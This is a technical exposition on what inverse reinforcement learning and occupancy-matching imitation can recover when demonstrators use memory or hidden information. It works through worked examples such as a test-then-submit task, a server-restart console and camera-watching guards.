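All these finite guarantees need a machine of limited size, and some simple goals need large ones. Suppose a release requires ten checks in any order. The machine has to track which checks are done, which takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ nodes. On a 16-state environment, the sufficient depth $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ is then almost 17 million steps. Ten yes-or-no flags would hold the same information compactly, but the SAT method searches over individual nodes and can't use that shorter form. If the goal is to return every tool one borrows, with no limit on how many one may borrow, no finite machine is large enough, because the count has no upper bound. The cautious agent's return so far poses a similar problem, because it can take a different value after almost every history.

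An observer rarely knows in advance how many nodes the machine needs. No machine fits if the limit is too low, and if it is too high, many machines fit when the histories are short, as in the block-stacking task.

A reward machine that predicts every reward may also have too few nodes for the agent to act well if the agent doesn't see the full state. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and can see only the room it is in. A machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie predicts every reward, but doesn't track where the cookie might be. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes a building in which the agent must visit one room before it can earn a reward in another, and needs a key to open a door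 on the way. The smallest correct reward machine has two nodes, which record whether the agent has made the required visit. They don't record whether the agent has the key, because the key affects where the agent can go and never directly what it earns. Wu and colleagues therefore infer a second automaton to predict the next observation, and give the agent the nodes of both.

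## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover when the record omits what the demonstrator knew?

Even a complete record of behaviour leaves some doubt about the reward behind it. If the record omits something the demonstrator knew, an observer can become sure of a reward that is badly wrong. One theorem helps explain both problems by showing how much the data determine about the reward and where the argument needs a Markov state.

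### The reward behind a noisy expert

The theorem is about a demonstrator who maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. At each step, the bonus is the entropy of its choice times a temperature $\lambda$, so a higher temperature means more random behaviour. Let $V(s)$ be the most it can expect from state $s$ onwards, bonuses included, and let $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]$ be the value of taking action $a$ first. The best policy is then

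$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda},\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms of the policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

An observer with unlimited data knows $\pi$ and the dynamics, but not $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the behaviour does not constrain $V$. If we replace $V$ with any function $v$, the formula gives a reward for which the observed policy is optimal and $v$ is the value function.

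To check this, note that the formula makes $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')\mid s,a]$ equal to $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Substituting this for $Q$ in the equation for $V$ gives

$$\lambda\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s),$$

because the action probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation that defines the value function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that this equation has only one solution, since applying its right-hand side to two candidate solutions shrinks the gap between them by a factor of at least $\gamma$.

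Two rewards therefore explain the same behaviour exactly when they differ by $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$ for some function $\Phi$. This is potential shaping, with the sign of $\Phi$ reversed. This matches a count of the unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown values, but the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, which leaves the $n$ values of $\Phi$ undetermined.

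Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. An agent with this reward and the same bonus for randomness would repeat the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state, even in a rearranged building where the same actions led elsewhere.

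Rewards that depend on the next state are even more ambiguous. Suppose a software deployment succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure, so both lead to the same behaviour. If a better server raises the success rate to 90%, the expected rewards become 1 and 1.8. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ambiguity alone rules out any general guarantee that a reward learned under one set of dynamics has the right optimal policies under another.

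### Removing the ambiguity

One way to determine $V$ is to assume that we already know the reward for one "anchor" action $a_s$ in each state. If that reward is zero, the formula becomes

$$V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a_s]-\lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

$V$ is the only unknown here, and the equation again has a unique solution. In John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacement, and the modeller specifies its cost in advance.

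Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous. Each view is right for a different use of the model. An anchor never stops the model from fitting the behaviour, so it does no harm if the environment stays the same. But it requires a separate assumption about the reward in every state, and if those assumptions are false, the model may mispredict behaviour in a new environment despite fitting behaviour in the old one perfectly.

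Another way is to watch the same reward at work twice. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward but have different discounts, $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, or face different dynamics, $P$ and $\tilde P$. Cao and colleagues call the pair "value-distinguishing" if the equations

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

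hold only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. They prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant. There are $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. If the environments are nearly alike, however, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

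Different discounts alone aren't always enough to determine the rewards. In the test-then-submit task, with the "tested" bit in the state, two discounts determine the rewards for testing and submitting in the tested state, but only the difference between them in the untested state. The agent never returns to the untested state, so adding the same amount to both rewards there changes no decision under any discount. Cao and colleagues make the same point about starting states that an agent never revisits.

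### What the proof needs from the state

Each step of the argument uses one or more of the Markov assumptions:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Estimate $\pi(a\mid s)$ by counting the demonstrator's choices in $s$ | Memoryless demonstrator |
| Estimate $P(s'\mid s,a)$ by counting what follows | Markov dynamics |
| Write the immediate reward as $r(s,a)$ | Markov reward |
| Write the value of the future as $V(s)$ | Markov dynamics and Markov reward |
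| Conclude that the ambiguity is one number per state | All of the above |

The counting steps produce numbers even when the assumptions fail. If two different pasts can lead to the same record, the count averages over them, and the rest of the calculation uses that average as the demonstrator's policy.

Economists use a version of the model, called dynamic discrete choice, that allows some hidden knowledge. At each step, the demonstrator sees a bonus or penalty for each action, called a shock, that the observer can't see. It picks the best action given these shocks and never deliberately randomises. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of a demonstrator with an entropy bonus. Kang shows that no data on states and actions can distinguish the two kinds of demonstrator.

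This only works if the hidden knowledge is short-lived. Rawat and Rust's condition lets the next shock depend on the next state but not on the current shock, and lets the current shock influence the next state only through the action. A doctor's private conversation with a patient meets the condition if the patient's wishes vary independently between visits and don't affect recovery. The condition fails if the same patient always prefers tablets, and it fails for the "tested" bit, which lasts until the episode ends. Methods for persistent shocks exist, but Rawat and Rust describe them as computationally burdensome.

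### What the test screen seems to show

The expert in the test-then-submit task tests once and then submits. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing has weight 1 and submitting has weight 0.9. A learner that records only the screen therefore fits a memoryless policy that tests with probability $1/1.9\approx0.526$ and submits with probability 0.474. It also correctly observes that testing leads back to the same screen and submitting ends the episode.

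Suppose the temperature is 1 and testing earns 0. Let $V$ be the value of being at the screen. For testing, the formula gives

$$0=\log 0.526+V-0.9V,$$

so $V\approx6.42$. For submitting, it gives $r=\log0.474+V\approx5.67$.

An agent that maximises this reward submits at once, because waiting only delays the reward. It scores 5.67 under the learned reward and 0 under the true one. In the fitted model, testing is noise because it returns the demonstrator to the same state.

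A different potential would not help. If $V$ has any value $v$, the rewards are about $-0.64+0.1v$ for testing and $-0.75+v$ for submitting. Testing forever is then worth $v-6.42$, always less than the $v-0.75$ for submitting immediately. Changing the temperature only rescales the rewards. More data would not help either, because the learner already has the expert's exact frequencies.

When the record includes the missing bit, the theorem gives the correct rewards. It requires every action to have nonzero probability, because $\log 0$ is infinite, so suppose the demonstrator pursues the true reward at a temperature of 0.1. The demonstrator then tests untested code more than 99.9% of the time and submits tested code about 65% of the time. If we again fix the reward for testing at 0, the formula for testing in the tested state gives $V\approx1.04$. The reward for submitting tested code is therefore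 $0.1\log0.65+1.04\approx1$, and the same calculation gives 0 for submitting untested code. Both match the true reward.

### Running the theorem on histories

When nobody knows which bit is missing, we can use the whole history as the state. Every step of the proof then goes through if the record contains everything the demonstrator observed:

$$r(h,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid h)+V(h)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(h')\mid h,a].$$

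The difficulty is that $V$ now has one free value per history. When the state includes the bit, the testing task has two free values, one for untested code and one for tested code. With histories, it has one for every number of tests the agent might have run. An observer also has to see many episodes, because no history repeats within an episode.

A second environment no longer solves the problem either. Suppose the task continues indefinitely, and let $k$ be any function of the history. At each step $t$, we subtract $\gamma k(h_t)$ from the reward, and at the next step we add $k(h_t)$, whatever the demonstrator did in between. The two changes cancel after discounting, so they can't affect any decision. The added term is a legitimate Markov reward on histories, because the next history includes the previous one. So two environments with the same discount can never determine a general reward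 on histories, even up to a constant.

That ambiguity is harmless as long as the discount stays the same. With two discounts, there is a similar trick that adds

$$k(h_{t-1})-(\gamma+\tilde\gamma)\,k(h_t)+\gamma\tilde\gamma\,k(h_{t+1})$$

to the reward at each step. Under either discount, the terms cancel over the future, apart from an amount that the current history has already fixed. Neither demonstrator changes its behaviour, but one with a third discount might. The anchor method still works on histories, although it requires a known reward after every possible past.

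Much of this freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the hidden state and action, and the observer knows the dynamics and the observation probabilities. The expected reward after a history is then $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, where $b$ is the demonstrator's belief, so there is again only one unknown for each hidden state and action. Ordinary shaping over hidden states remains possible. Poor observations may add further ambiguity. For example, if a robot can never learn anything about which of two rooms it is in, and each is always equally likely, its behaviour depends only on the average of the two rooms' rewards.

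Cao and colleagues proved their theorem for finitely many states, so it does not directly cover beliefs, which vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to a very general class of state and action spaces, which includes beliefs. Its results apply to episodes of fixed length and policies that depend only on the current state and time, so the belief has to serve as the state.

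They also show that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. (The error measure gives little weight to directions that the behaviour barely reveals.) This holds even when no reward in the chosen class explains the expert exactly, in which case the estimate approaches the best available fit. A missing variable can make that fit useless, as it does on the test screen, and faster convergence then only means that the learner settles on a useless estimate sooner.

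### Demonstrators who see only part of the world

Choi and Kim extended IRL from MDPs to POMDPs in 2011. They apply Bayes' rule to the recorded observations and actions to turn each demonstration into a sequence of beliefs, and look for a reward under which the expert outperforms alternative policies by a margin. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) that using such a margin works well only when one reward is clearly better than the others, and that imperfect demonstrations make it unclear which reward is best. They also say that earlier belief-based methods handled only tens of states.

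Djeumou and colleagues keep the beliefs but replace the margin with the entropy model. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of known features, such as whether the agent has reached its target. From $N$ demonstrations, they estimate the expert's discounted feature total as

$$\bar\phi=\frac1N\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\ \sum_t\gamma^t\sum_s b_t(s)\,\phi(s,a_t).$$

The algorithm then searches for the most random policy with the same total. The weights that enforce the match become the learned reward.

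In an MDP, this problem is convex, so an algorithm can find the global optimum. In a POMDP, the policy has to act the same way in all states that produce the same observation. This constraint contains the product of two unknowns, how often the agent visits a state and what it does on seeing an observation, which makes the problem nonconvex. Djeumou and colleagues solve a series of linear approximations and check after each one that the new policy is an improvement. The result is only locally optimal, but the method handles tens of thousands of states.

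The most informative experiment uses a maze with 14 cells, where the learner sees only which neighbouring cells are walls, so six corridor cells look identical. One expert saw its exact position, and a second had the learner's limited view plus 15 memory states. A memoryless learner's return was 57% lower when it learned from the first expert than when it learned from the second. For a learner with ten memory states, the return was 18% lower.

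The two experts earned almost the same reward (48.22 and 47.83), so seeing more gave little advantage in itself, but it made the expert harder to learn from. A belief computed from the observations also leaves out evidence in this case. If an expert who knows its position turns left, the turn is evidence about that position, but the usual belief update assumes that whoever chose the action had no extra knowledge.

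Djeumou and colleagues then gave the learner part of the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid the traps". The learner's policy had to avoid the traps with a probability of at least 0.9. Under this requirement, learning from a better-informed expert caused almost no loss, whether or not the learner's policy had memory. This is useful in practice, but the requirement also gave the learner much of the information it was supposed to infer, since avoiding traps was one of only three features whose importance it had to learn.

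### Beliefs or preferences?

So far, the observer has either known the demonstrator's beliefs or been able to compute them. If those beliefs are also unknown, the same choices can fit very different preferences.

Suppose a developer decides whether to run an optional check before submitting code. Running the check has a reward of $-1$ and catches any bug, while submitting a bug has a reward of $-L$. If the developer thinks a bug has probability $p$, then at temperature 1 the log-odds of running the check are $pL-1$. An observer who sees the developer run it 73% of the time can infer log-odds of 1, so $pL=2$. A believed bug probability of 10% with $L=20$ fits this behavior as well as one of 50% with $L=4$.

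The difference affects whether an assistant should run the check when the next change is known to have a 10% risk of a bug. The check is worth running if a bug causes a loss of 20, which makes the expected loss 2, but it wastes time if a bug causes a loss of 4, which makes the expected loss 0.4.

A developer's private knowledge can cause exactly the same error as a false belief. Perhaps 10% of all recorded changes contain bugs, but the developer has read these particular changes and knows they are unusually risky. An observer who assumes this average rate will infer a cost of 20 when the true cost is 4.

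More data of the same kind won't solve this problem. With ten states and three actions, choices supply 20 independent probabilities, but the demonstrator's beliefs about transitions alone contain 270 independent numbers, and the rewards and discount are also unknown. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually address this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. They call this a strong assumption. Model-free methods, which learn from recorded transitions without estimating $P$, also rely on this assumption because they use the transitions that happened in place of those the person expected.

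Inference can also run from known rewards to unknown beliefs. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, though few everyday tasks have such an obvious reward. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they estimated how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They argued that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal choices.

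If neither beliefs nor rewards are known, it is safer to report a set of possible explanations than a single one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) takes this approach from economics. Its basic method tests whether any utility function could explain the choices and, if so, constructs a set of functions that do. It also covers Bayesian agents who choose how carefully to observe, and shows how to reconstruct the costs of continuing and stopping for an agent that gathers evidence until it decides, such as a developer who keeps testing code until it seems safe to submit.

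Some predictions can be made without knowing which explanation is true. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that certain predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward that fits the data. One example is how the developer would respond to any change in the cost of running the check. If the cost rises from 1 to 2, the log-odds fall from 1 to 0 under either explanation.

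### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

No formula describes exactly how people choose, so it matters whether a small error in the model of the demonstrator causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate study this for three standard models. The first assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, and the second is the entropy model used above. The third, called Boltzmann-rational, makes better actions more likely but computes their values as if the demonstrator would act optimally from then on.

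How much error a model of the demonstrator can tolerate depends on what we require of the learned reward. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the entropy and Boltzmann models tolerate only a wrong temperature, which just rescales the reward. If it only has to give the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates any demonstrator who gives every action a nonzero probability and the best actions the highest. The optimality model tolerates no error under either requirement.

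Even the more forgiving standard doesn't help when the state is wrong. Testing is the more common action on the test screen, at 52.6%, so a Boltzmann learner infers that testing is optimal and tests forever. The entropy learner, using the same data, submits at once, and both earn 0.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they are opposites. With any error in the assumed discount or dynamics, however small, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, except in trivial environments where actions make no difference.

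Shaping shows why. Suppose the demonstrator's discount is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. Add $1000\,[\Phi(s)-0.9\,\Phi(s')]$ to the reward. The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change. At a discount of 0.91, however, the addition is no longer pure shaping:

$$1000\,[\Phi(s)-0.9\,\Phi(s')]=1000\,[\Phi(s)-0.91\,\Phi(s')]+10\,\Phi(s').$$

To the learner, this reward strongly favours states where $\Phi$ is high. Subtracting the same term would make it strongly disfavour those states, again without changing behaviour, so the learner must infer the same reward in both cases. As the multiplier grows, the two rewards approach opposites, and any single answer must be far from at least one of them.

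This result applies to false beliefs. If a demonstrator plans with mistaken transition probabilities and the learner assumes the correct ones, the learner infers the reward using the wrong dynamics. So even if rational expectations nearly holds, meaning the demonstrator's beliefs are close to the true dynamics, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be nearly correct.

These are worst cases, though. The discount example requires a reward in which shaping vastly outweighs everything that affects behaviour, and we may have good reason to think people's rewards aren't like that. Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous behavioural model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward, but they add that their proof uses only rewards very close to zero and that excluding such rewards would be natural. They also cite an empirical study by Chan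 and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

Skalse and Abate cite a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a learner can't reliably infer both the reward and the demonstrator's behavioural model from demonstrations alone. Even if the learner prefers the simplest combination of the two, some degenerate combinations will always fit the demonstrations and be simple enough to accept. Observing the demonstrator for longer doesn't rule these out, so the learner needs other evidence, such as the developer's report of how likely a bug seemed.

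## Does acting as often as the expert in each state mean doing as well?

Occupancy matching copies how often the expert takes each action in each state, without inferring the expert's reward or beliefs. Unlike IRL, it also works when the expert uses memory. But it fails if the record omits part of the state or if the reward depends on the past.

### Why equal frequencies give equal returns

Because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, an expert $\pi_E$ and a learner $\pi$ differ in return by

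$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\big[d_{\pi_E}(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\big]\,R(s,a).$$

If the occupancies are equal, the returns are equal for any $R$. The calculation requires a Markov reward, but it holds however either party chooses its actions.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this fact. In highway driving, they could list what matters, such as collisions, speed and lane, but they didn't trust themselves to set the weights. They assumed that the true reward is $w\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ is a list of $k$ known features between 0 and 1 and $w$ is a list of unknown weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. A policy's return is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is its expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's,

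$$|J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)|=|w\cdot(\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi))|\le\|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The algorithm starts with any policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, and repeats. Once the margin falls below $\varepsilon$, some mixture of the policies has feature totals within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. To follow the mixture, an agent randomly draws one policy according to the mixture's probabilities at the start of each episode and uses it until the episode ends.

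Abbeel and Ng prove that $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's expected return with probability $1-\delta$. With ten features ($k=10$), a discount of $\gamma=0.9$ and an allowed loss of $\varepsilon=1$ (returns can reach 10), this is about 12,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence, however many states there are. The reward weights that the algorithm finds need not resemble the true ones.

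If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error in the approximation. That error can be large when an important feature is missing. In the test-then-submit task, if the features describe only the screen and the action, the closest fit to the true reward gives 0.5 for every submission, which is always wrong by half the reward at stake.

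Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped the list of features and let the reward be any function of state and action. They proved that running IRL with no restriction on the reward, then training a policy on the inferred reward with a bonus for randomness, produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The inferred rewards rise for state-action pairs that the learner visits less often than the expert and fall for pairs it visits more often, until the frequencies match. Abbeel and Ng's method corresponds to allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

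Exact matching is a bad idea with limited data because it prevents the learner from doing anything that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's practical algorithm therefore trains a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert. In the ideal case, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when the two measures are equal.

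The guarantee for an imperfect match uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If we rescale each occupancy measure to sum to 1 and call the results $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$, then for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$,

$$|J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi).$$

Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, rely on this bound. The fraction is the largest possible return, so if 1% of the expert's frequencies are in the wrong place, the learner loses at most 1% of that maximum. (The bound doubles if rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the case in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023).)

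### Experts with a memory

Most of these methods search only for memoryless policies, while people who give demonstrations remember what happened earlier. In an MDP, this mismatch doesn't affect the guarantee. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that for every policy whose occupancy measure is sigma-finite, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure. Sigma-finite means you can divide the states and actions into countably many parts, each with a finite expected count. Any discount below 1 ensures this, because it limits the total count to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

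For finitely many states and actions, the proof is short. Let $d_\pi(s)=\sum_a d_\pi(s,a)$ be how often the policy visits $s$, and define the memoryless policy by averaging over the expert's histories:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_\pi(s)}.$$

Every visit to a state is either the start of an episode or follows some earlier state and action. If $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, then

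$$d_\pi(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s)\,\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

This holds for any $\pi$, with or without memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The visits of $\tilde\pi$ satisfy the same equation. For any two solutions, the sum of their absolute differences is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it must be zero. So $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ visit each state equally often. Since $\tilde\pi$ also takes each action in the same proportion as $\pi$ in each state, the full occupancy measures are equal.

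The proof assumes Markov dynamics, and the step from occupancies to returns assumes a Markov reward, but neither requires a memoryless demonstrator. Suppose a guard alternates strictly between two cameras, starting with A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guard's discounted counts are 5.26 looks at A and 4.74 at B. A guard who picks a camera at random each time, with a 52.6% chance of A, has the same expected counts and so earns the same expected return under any fixed reward per look at each camera.

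Laroche and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had formally proved the theorem before, but the discounted version is older. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, credit a proof to Borkar in 1988 and explain that it extends to very general state spaces. Laroche and colleagues mainly add the undiscounted case, where some condition is necessary. For example, an agent that never leaves one state might save a file once and then wait forever. Without discounting, its counts are one save and infinitely many waits. A memoryless agent can't match those counts, because it either never saves or saves infinitely often.

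To estimate $\tilde\pi$, the learner must weight each recorded action by $\gamma^t$. Counting actions without these weights gives the wrong policy if the demonstrator has a memory. For the test-then-submit expert, it gives a submission probability of 0.5, while the matching policy submits with probability 0.474.

The theorem also doesn't cover memory that lasts from one episode to the next, because the demonstrator then has no single occupancy measure. Suppose a developer submits untested code in the first half of the recorded episodes, then learns to test first and always does so in the second half. The pooled data have the same frequencies as a policy that picks one of these two habits at random at the start of each episode, and a memoryless policy can match those frequencies. If the state includes the "tested" bit, that memoryless policy earns 0.45, the developer's average over all the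 recorded episodes, although the developer now earns 0.9.

### A perfect match that submits untested code

A demonstrator with a Markov reward and a full view of the state gains nothing from memory. When memory does help an expert, it is often because the reward depends on the past. The guard probably alternates so that neither camera goes unwatched for long, but the random guard ignores camera B for five looks in a row about 4% of the time.

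The test-then-submit task shows how much this can cost. In the IRL example, a learner that recorded only the screen fitted a policy that submits with probability 0.474. A memoryless policy that submits with probability $p$ has discounted counts of

$$\frac{1-p}{1-0.9(1-p)}\ \text{tests}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p}{1-0.9(1-p)}\ \text{submissions}.$$

For the fitted policy, these are 1 and 0.9, the same as the expert's. This example comes from Laroche and colleagues, where an agent loops a fixed number of times, here once, and then stops. They use it to stress that equal occupancies don't mean equal trajectories. The fitted policy earns 0.43 and produces the expert's sequence, one test and then a submission, in only 25% of episodes. It submits untested code in 47% of episodes and reruns the tests needlessly in the other 28%.

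The "tested" bit reveals what went wrong:

| Discounted count | Expert | Matched policy |
|---|---|---|
| Test untested code | 1 | 0.53 |
| Submit untested code | 0 | 0.47 |
| Retest tested code | 0 | 0.47 |
| Submit tested code | 0.9 | 0.43 |

In both columns, the two kinds of test add up to 1 and the two kinds of submission add up to 0.9. A learner that records only the screen observes only these sums.

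Better optimisation can't help, because only one memoryless policy has any given occupancy measure, apart from its choices in states it never visits (a theorem Ho and Ermon cite). Every method that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore finds the policy that earns 0.474, while the best memoryless policy submits 24% of the time and earns 0.52. Choosing a different measure of mismatch doesn't help either, because every such measure is zero when the two occupancies are equal. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that still describes imitation as occupancy matching, treats this choice as the central design question.

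Recording more can at least expose the problem, though the learner still can't match the expert without memory. Suppose after a submission the website shows whether it accepted the code. The expert then sees the acceptance page with a discounted frequency of 0.81, and no memoryless policy gets above 0.47. In an MDP, the occupancy measures that memoryless policies can reach form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and by the equivalence theorem no history-dependent policy can get outside it. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* shows that for policies that see only observations, the region is defined by polynomial constraints, so its sides can be curved, and the occupancy measure of an expert with memory may lie outside it.

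### When the observations match but the states don't

The second failure can occur even when the learner has a memory. Suppose a message reports that either server A or server B has failed, with equal probability. A console then appears with a restart button for each server, and it looks the same in both cases. Restarting the failed server earns a reward of 1. The expert reads the message and presses the correct button, for a return of 0.9.

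Each message has a frequency of 0.5, and each button has a discounted frequency of 0.45. A learner that ignores the message and tosses a coin matches these numbers and earns 0.45. A learner that reads the message and always restarts the *other* server also matches them, but earns 0. At the console, this second learner never takes the same action as the expert in the same true state, yet it can't be distinguished from the expert by comparing single observations and actions.

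For algorithms that use observations instead of states, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) suggests adding recent observations to the input or using a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. In adversarial imitation, both the policy and the classifier need this memory. If only the policy has it, the classifier will still accept the learner that always restarts the wrong server.

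Matching beliefs and actions would catch that learner, because after the message the belief is certain. Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*, proved that the mismatch in how often two policies visit each hidden state is never larger than the mismatch in their belief-action frequencies. Rafailov and colleagues state a longer chain of inequalities:

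$$D(\text{observations, actions})\;\le\;D(\text{states, actions})\;\le\;D(\text{beliefs, actions}).$$

The second inequality gives the guarantee. It holds because the hidden state can be drawn at random from the belief in the same way for both policies, and processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. Matching observations isn't enough, because the left side of the first inequality can be zero while the middle is large. The first inequality holds when the state determines the observation, as at the console, but not in general. Suppose a light is equally likely to be red or green in every state, and one policy goes left on red and right on green while another does the reverse. Their state-action frequencies are equal, but their observation-action frequencies don't overlap.

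The second inequality also requires that the expert's actions reveal nothing about the state beyond what the recorded history does. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition benign because it excludes only experts who see the true state, and no learner could hope to compete with them. But imitating such an expert can also keep the learner from doing as well as it could. Suppose that there is no message and the expert learns by telephone which server has failed. The learner's belief stays at 50–50, and tossing a coin matches the expert's belief-action frequencies exactly. If the console also has a diagnostic button that identifies the failed server, the learner could do much better by pressing it first, but an imitator never presses it because the expert never needs to.

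In practice, a neural network usually has to learn a summary of the history to use in place of the belief. Gangwani and colleagues warn that a network trained only to reduce the mismatch may do so by ignoring the history, which makes the expert and the learner look alike. They therefore also train it to predict observations and actions.

### Matching whole histories

Using the full history as the state avoids both failures. Each history can occur at only one step, so matching occupancies over histories requires the learner to give every possible record of an episode the same probability as the expert does. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) credits Finn and colleagues with proposing to match trajectory distributions at the same time as Ho and Ermon proposed to match occupancies.

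Let $\Pr_E$ and $\Pr_\pi$ be the two distributions over complete records, and let $F$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a record. Then

$$\big|\mathbb E_E[F]-\mathbb E_\pi[F]\big|\le D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\Pr\nolimits_E,\Pr\nolimits_\pi).$$

$F$ can depend on the past in any way, so the bound covers goals that no Markov reward can express. It also covers scores that depend on hidden states, provided the expert and the learner both act only on the recorded history. For any given record, the hidden states then have the same probabilities under either policy.

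A learner that knows the expert never randomises can do this from one demonstration of test-then-submit. The worst case requires far more. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that with $S$ states and $H$ steps, even $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ demonstrations may leave an average total variation distance of at least $1/(2e)\approx0.18$. With 11 states and ten steps, that is almost a billion demonstrations.

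Their expert behaves the same way in every episode until the last step, when its choice between two actions depends on the entire sequence of states so far. In the example with 11 states, there are a billion equally likely sequences. After a billion random draws, about 37% of the sequences haven't appeared. The learner can only guess the action for those, with an even chance of being wrong, even if it knows the dynamics. Learners that imitate from histories therefore need the expert's memory to be limited or regular in some way.

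A learner can also match less than the full history. Lazzati and Metelli study experts who care about risk as well as average return. In one example, an episode gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1. The expert always brings the total to 1. The memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the first reward was. Its average total is also 1, but the total is 0 in a quarter of episodes and 2 in another quarter.

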